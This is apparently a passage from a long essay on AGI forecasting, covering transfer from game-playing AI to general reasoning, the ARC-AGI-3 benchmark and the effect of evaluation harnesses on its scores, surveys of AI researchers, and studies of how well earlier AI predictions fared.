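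At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score was at the level of a silver medal. People first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

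Larson could fairly answer that formal proof is another game, with fixed rules and a set objective. AlphaProof is good evidence that the method carries over to problems with a reliable checker, but not that it carries over to a Manhattan street.

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, traces part of the idea behind them to poker. In a 2024 talk, he recalled that a poker program he had helped build lost to professionals in 2015. It acted almost instantly, while people thought hard about difficult hands. In later tests, letting a program compute for about 20 seconds before acting improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. His next program, Libratus, beat four leading professionals in 2017.

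When Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, fourteen months before it released o1-preview, he wrote that he would try to make the methods he had used in games "truly general". He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 5,200 with search but only about 3,000 without it. By the usual formula for ratings, that gap means the version without search would win roughly one game in 300,000 against the version with it.

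This is a serious problem for Larson's verdict that game research was a dead end, although mainly the lesson about thinking time carried over. Poker programs calculate strategies that an opponent cannot exploit, but reasoning models do nothing similar when they work through an algebra problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo's kind of search while developing its reasoning model R1, and had given it up. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, but a half-written argument can continue in vastly more ways, and the researchers could not train a network to judge reliably which ones were promising. Reinforcement learning, another part of AlphaGo's method, worked much better on its own. The researchers gave the model problems with checkable answers, let it write at any length and rewarded it for correct answers. An early version's score on a difficult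 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### Language models that practise on games

Two experiments from 2025 tested transfer from games directly. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by having it play Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against itself. They reported that it improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, without seeing any mathematics problems during this training. It did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player. The researchers noticed that the model had started to work through cases one at a time and calculate expected values, which are useful habits in both poker and mathematics.

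In *Play to Generalize*, Xie and colleagues used the video game Snake and puzzles about rotated objects to train a model that can read images. Its scores on visual mathematics tests rose by about three percentage points on average, which put it slightly ahead of similar models trained on mathematics problems.

The main doubt about these gains is whether other training would have produced them too. A base model such as Qwen3-4B-Base has learned to predict text but has had little training in answering questions, so almost any further training may help it finish an answer in the right form. When Liu and colleagues used a model already trained to reason, the gain was only 2%.

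Qwen models also respond strangely to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded an older Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Both game experiments began with Qwen models, so a proper control would be a copy that played just as many games with the winners picked at random. A later version of *SPIRAL* reports gains on Llama models too, so a peculiarity of Qwen is less likely to explain all the gains.

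The closest result to an independent replication comes from *lmgame-Bench* (2025). Hu and colleagues found that training a language model on a single game helped it with unfamiliar games and planning problems. This supports some transfer, but between tasks that are more alike than poker and mathematics.

Studies of chess lessons for children have had a similar problem with comparisons. Many small studies found that chess improved schoolwork, but often the children in the comparison group had received no special lessons of any kind. In an English trial with about 4,000 pupils in 100 schools, published in 2016, a year of chess lessons made no detectable difference to mathematics results a year later. Skill at games transfers weakly in people too, although they plainly have general intelligence, so weak transfer does not distinguish machines from people.

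### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the best current test of whether AI systems can handle unfamiliar games. It contains 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all of the games, while the best AI model at launch scored 0.37%.

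The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the launch rules set it at

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1% on that level. The formula makes a middling score hard to interpret. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human standard would score about 63%, and so might one that played perfectly on some levels and failed the rest.

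Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. In his summer newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He remarked that anyone who extended the trend would expect models to master the test by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

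The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each position and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps nothing from one move to the next except the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. For Astra, these tools preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

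Memory seems to have mattered much more than the amount of thinking. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% at different settings, and many of those runs cost more.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compressed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall score as 38.3% with these settings, compared with the official 7.8%. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claimed a threefold one, so the two scores may not come from the same set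 of games.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's higher score to its harness, the software around the model. This would be a strong objection if the harness contained knowledge of the games. Such knowledge can make a score misleading. When researchers working with Duke University wrote a harness for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game with the harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses of that kind but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them clearly.

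ARC Prize publishes both results because the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since all the models play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to deciding whether a system can do what people do, because most definitions of AGI are based on abilities, and people are allowed to remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

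Astra also played efficiently, using fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort. That standard was the median number of actions among people who completed the level. At launch, The Decoder had described a harder standard, the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

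AlphaZero and MuZero could not have done this, because both would have needed long training on each new game. Astra worked out the rules as it played, and kept short notes on where objects were and what each control did. But Astra was a general system whose abilities came from training on a huge range of text and tasks, so its success is not evidence that skill at games makes a system general.

Some of the improvement in AI models may also come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor when a game combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with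 Opus 5 having been trained on this kind of game, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did. Astra may have gained from similar practice.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users had found faults in it. If the model used the Provider Adapter harness, the score had risen by 0.1 percentage points since September. ARC Prize had said it was not claiming that the earlier Astra was AGI, because the games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Larson makes the same distinction between a game and a street.

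### Which forecasters rely on games

The best-known forecasts of AGI do not base their dates even partly on success at games, contrary to what Larson's charge implies. Kurzweil set his date of 2029 before AlphaGo or its successors existed, and he bases it on the price of computing and the study of the brain. His 2024 book discusses those systems as signs of progress.

Cotra's forecast compares the computation that developers can afford with the computation that training might require, and a victory at Go changes neither amount. Some data on computing trends do include game programs. In 2018, for example, OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. That figure depends on how much computation AlphaGo Zero used, regardless of how well it played.

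The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Larson's objection can be restated for this kind of forecast, because METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The group tried to allow for this in one of its methods, which estimates when AI systems will master a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for what the tests leave out, such as very large programs and work without quick feedback. These additions rest largely on judgement. Still, unlike playing Breakout, writing software is part of building AI.

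The assumption Larson describes is easier to find among researchers who build game-playing systems. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues proposed that trial and error in pursuit of reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. They used AlphaZero as an example because it had learned subtle ideas about Go and chess while being trained only to win. They suggested, without saying when, that powerful reinforcement-learning systems in rich enough environments could be a solution to AGI.

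## What AI researchers expect, and how earlier AI forecasts turned out

Silver and his colleagues thought that a method researchers already had might be enough to reach AGI. Most AI researchers surveyed on the subject doubt this, but many of them still say when they expect AGI.

### Surveys on missing ideas

In the best-known survey, published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

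AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked or studied mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of a smaller group interested in AGI.

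The question covers all current approaches, not just language models, which makes the result more striking. But the society ran its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents could have counted them either as a current approach or as a departure from it. The society also didn't ask about dates, so respondents could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected the missing idea next year or next century.

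According to The Decoder, the panel behind the study thought AI still needed long-term planning, learning that continues after training, memory for particular events, and a better grasp of causes. The last is close to Larson's missing component. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on the explicit logic and rules that McCarthy preferred, though it is hard to say what "half" means here. Language models have since become very good at mathematics without anyone building such rules into them, though some of the best results rely on Lean, a symbolic program, to check the proofs.

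A newer survey found less doubt about current methods. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. Of those researchers, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small, and the question differed from the one in the society's survey, so the drop from 76% does not show that researchers changed their minds.

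Cybernews also asked the same 103 people when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. About 23 people said that AGI already existed, another 45 expected it within five years, and 54 said it needed a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who thought AGI existed also thought it still needed a breakthrough, the 54 must come from the other 80 people. Only 35 of those 80 did not expect AGI within five years, so at least 19 people expected AGI within five years and also thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

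Those 19 may be wrong, but they evidently don't share Larson's view that a missing concept rules out a forecast.

Where researchers work seems to affect what they expect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see results before anyone else, but they also have more money at stake. A survey of mostly academic researchers, such as the society's, probably overstates how sceptical the field is as a whole.

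### What prominent researchers say

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He favors systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds them. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that a new design would replace the current kind of language model in "probably three to five years."

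Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He thought models generalised far worse than people and that nobody had fixed this by making them bigger. He said it would take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs as well as more scaling. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes him saying that AGI is "probably 3–5 years away", and in January 2026 he put the chance of it by the end of the decade at 50%. He has suggested a high standard for AGI, which is whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. That would require conceptual innovation.

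The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, mostly predicts when AGI will not arrive. In early 2025 he predicted that it would not arrive that year. He has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten hard tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis all think an important idea is missing, and all three give dates or odds. A defender of Larson could reply that they have candidates for the missing idea and are only estimating how long the engineering will take. That is plausible for LeCun, who has published his preferred design. But if the reply is right, the idea isn't missing in Larson's sense, and his argument no longer applies to it.

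Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most prominent person to think current methods may be enough. In February 2026 he told Patel he was 90% confident of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that his hunch was one to three years. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, he said it was still "missing something quite important", and mentioned that it didn't keep learning after its release. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that GPT-6 Astra might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

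Much of the disagreement is about continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. The panel behind the society's survey listed it as a gap, and so has Hassabis. Amodei told Patel that models might not need it, because they could learn enough in training and hold the rest in a long working memory. If he is right, engineering will close a gap that seems to need new ideas. Developers are already trying this approach, so they should find out within a few years.

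Apart from Marcus, all these people help lead companies that raise money on their view of what AI needs.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. Under the institute's definition, the system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

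The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of AGI arriving this century at 80%. Assuming it does arrive, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

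A forecast of what panellists will agree on differs slightly from a forecast of AGI, because panellists could be slow to accept that AGI has arrived. Readers confused the two when the panel began, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report to make the difference clear, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

AI Impacts has surveyed many more researchers. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

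Surveyed AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. The estimate changed most between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their even-odds date was 2098. This is very strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job. The instructions don't explain the gap either. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that the researchers told respondents in the previous round to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Perhaps respondents think of tests and software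 when they read "every task", but of surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation". The change of wording moved the answer by 56 years, more than all the progress in AI since 2016 has.

Turning the answers into a single date also requires choices. The researchers asked half the people for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance after 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps depend on judgement. Someone whose last answer is a 30% chance after 40 years has not given the year when the chance reaches 50%, so that date depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

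The sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect AGI sooner, are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to.

Metaculus forecasters give much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the site's definition of AGI too demanding because it requires skill at robotics, which lags behind other parts of AI, and too easy because it doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

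The AI Futures Project expects AGI even earlier. In November 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast that AI would outdo the best human experts at nearly all mental work "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

| Who gave the forecast | When | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | A system passes a handful of set tests | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | AI outdoes the best experts at nearly all mental work | About 2030 |
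| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | A system passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if this century |
| The institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if this century |
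| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

The dates in the table span seventy years, and each is the middle of a wide range. Better definitions would narrow the spread but not remove it, because people who answer the same question also disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

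Forecasts have also changed a lot. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. The institute's superforecasters now give roughly a 40% chance by 2047, under a definition that is probably harder to meet. Kokotajlo's views in 2018 implied even odds by about 2070. By early 2020 that date had moved to about 2050, and by the end of the year, after GPT-3, he gave even odds of passing a point of no return by 2030.

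*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) compares the dates that well-known forecasters have given for AGI. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. New models are informative, so forecasters should revise their dates in response. But people who revise in the same direction at the same time are probably reacting to the same few releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

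### Armstrong and Sotala's study of old predictions

Before he graded Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, Stuart Armstrong co-wrote *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

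The predicted years varied widely, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The joke that they predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to be saved by it, seems unfair. Of 55 predictions where the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The joke that AI is always about twenty years away had some support, since 21 of 62 expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

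Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, a finding people still repeat. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace explains that the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, where "expert authority" was one option. As a result, Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

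Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field. Overall, 36% of them fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for people working on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Some clustering therefore remains after the correction, but it is weakest in the last two groups, and each group is small.

It can be reasonable to keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, then until it arrived, the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving would always be about twenty years away, and a forecaster who knew the odds would keep giving that answer. The chance of sixty years without AGI would be about one in eight. That is evidence against the people who said "twenty years" in the 1950s, but weaker evidence than the joke that AGI is always twenty years away suggests.

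The collection also exaggerates how optimistic the field was, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie polled dozens of computer scientists, and most of them seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The whole poll appears to count as one prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

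The paper's discussion of why AI is hard to predict has held up better than its comparison of experts. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", or hard work and money, from insight. Managers can estimate grind reasonably well. Video games, for example, require a lot of creative work, but studios don't usually miss their release dates by absurd amounts. Mathematicians, by contrast, rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who treats AGI as grind must therefore show that no insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many had not done so.

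They accept that people could try to forecast insights, but say the margins of error would have to be much larger. This is a more moderate position than Larson's. Consistent with it, Armstrong once told an interviewer that AI would probably arrive in the next five to 80 years.

They also drew on research showing that experts judge best when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast test scores get that feedback within about a year, but people who forecast AGI have never had it.

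### Forecasts that people can score

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, but overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

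The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* When the institute scored the early results in 2025, it looked at four questions about AI, which covered three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in AI had given them 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the AI experts were closer on these questions.

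The same thing may be happening again. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

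The median expert also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from just over three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, or about ten months even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months. So either the experts expect a sharp slowdown, or they did not calculate what the trend implies.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. In February 2026 it graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. If the slower pace had continued, an event that the scenario put two years ahead would have taken about three. The group deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number, but some of the predictions were vague enough to allow generous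 grading.

General forecasters have mostly expected too little progress on benchmarks, while a group known for expecting AGI soon expected too much. These errors are not a good reason to move every AGI forecast earlier, because a benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Forecasters who underestimated the score may still have been right about the ability.

Skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to AGI either. Someone predicting next year's score can use a recent trend on a fixed test, with only a few months for something unexpected to happen, whereas AGI has no agreed test and may be decades away. The institute found no clear relationship between how well participants did on the early questions of its 2022 tournament and their views about long-run risks. The forecasters' early accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one view of the distant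 future over another.

The Olympiad question comes closest to a scored forecast of an event that needed a new idea. In 2022 language models were poor at competition mathematics, and nobody had built a reasoning model. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard. The forecasters gave odds without knowing what the method would be. Those odds look too low, but one result isn't enough to tell whether the experts were badly wrong or only unlucky.
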